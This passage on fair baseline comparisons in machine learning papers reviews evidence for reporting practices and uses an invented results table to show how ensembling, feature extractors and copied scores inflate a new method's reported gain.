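The evidence is strongest for practices that change the experiment. Matching feature extractors, using clean splits and comparing ensembles of equal size have each changed rankings or reduced reported gains. Sharing scoring code clearly has an effect too, because it removes arbitrary differences in how papers compute their scores.

The evidence for maintained leaderboards is only correlational. Ritzert found that papers were less likely to include an outdated baseline score for the Open Graph Benchmark, whose leaderboard makes good scores easy to find. But the leaderboard may not be the cause, because that benchmark also supplies fixed splits and scoring code, and the rate was lower on another fairly recent benchmark too.

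Corley and colleagues, Oh, and Dehghani and colleagues between them propose marking which results were copied and which were rerun, wording claims more carefully, and giving reviewers checklists. These proposals are sensible, but the papers don't report trials of them. Oh cites the ML Reproducibility Checklist, which the NeurIPS conference adopted, as a sign that the field can agree on reporting rules. Its adoption doesn't show that reporting improved, and Oh adds that current rules focus more on whether others can repeat an experiment than on whether its comparisons are fair.

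Zeng and colleagues found invalid tests just as often in journals with stricter policies, which is discouraging. A conference could measure the effect of its checklist by counting how many baseline scores had a stated source before and after it introduced the checklist.

### One results table, printed twice

All the numbers in this example are invented. A paper proposes a new image classifier and prints the usual table:

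| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 68.0% |
| Method A | 70.2% |
| Method B | 74.9% |
| New method | **77.8%** |

The new method appears to beat the baseline by 9.8 points and the previous record by 2.9. But its score comes from an ensemble of five networks, and the other three scores come from earlier papers. The rewritten table keeps those copied scores, adds their conditions and reruns every method under one protocol:

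| Method | Copied score and its conditions | Rerun: one network | Rerun: five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 68.0%: ResNet-18, one network, standard split | 73.8 ± 0.4% | 75.4% |
| Method A | 70.2%: ResNet-18, one network, standard split | 74.6 ± 0.5% | 76.2% |
| Method B | 74.9%: ResNet-50, one network, its authors' random split | 75.9 ± 0.4% | 77.5% |
| New method | – | 76.3 ± 0.4% | 77.8% |

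A note below the table gives the remaining conditions. All reruns in the table use ResNet-50 with the same pretrained weights, the standard split with a published list of items, and 50 trials to choose each method's settings on the validation data. The single-network column gives the mean and standard deviation of five training runs, and the last column gives the score from averaging the predictions of those five networks. The note also includes a rerun of the plain baseline on ResNet-18, which scored 68.3%, close to the copied 68.0%.

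The 9.8-point gap over the baseline now breaks down as

$$9.8=\underbrace{0.3}_{\text{rerun}}+\underbrace{5.5}_{\text{extractor}}+\underbrace{2.5}_{\text{method}}+\underbrace{1.5}_{\text{ensembling}}.$$

Ensembling accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.9-point gap over Method B. Another 1.0 is the difference between Method B's copied score and its rerun, which may come from the split or from something else in the new protocol. That leaves 0.4 for the new method.

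With five runs each, the 95% interval for that 0.4-point lead is about −0.2 to 1.0, so retraining noise alone could explain it. The interval is 1.9 to 3.1 for the lead over the baseline and 1.0 to 2.4 for the 1.7-point lead over Method A. These intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of test items, so the authors also publish every network's answer to every item.

The rewritten table takes 15 more training runs than the first one, not counting the search for settings or the check on ResNet-18. The authors can now write that, on this dataset and with this extractor, their method beats the plain baseline by about 2.5 points and Method A by about 1.7, and that they can't yet tell whether it beats Method B.
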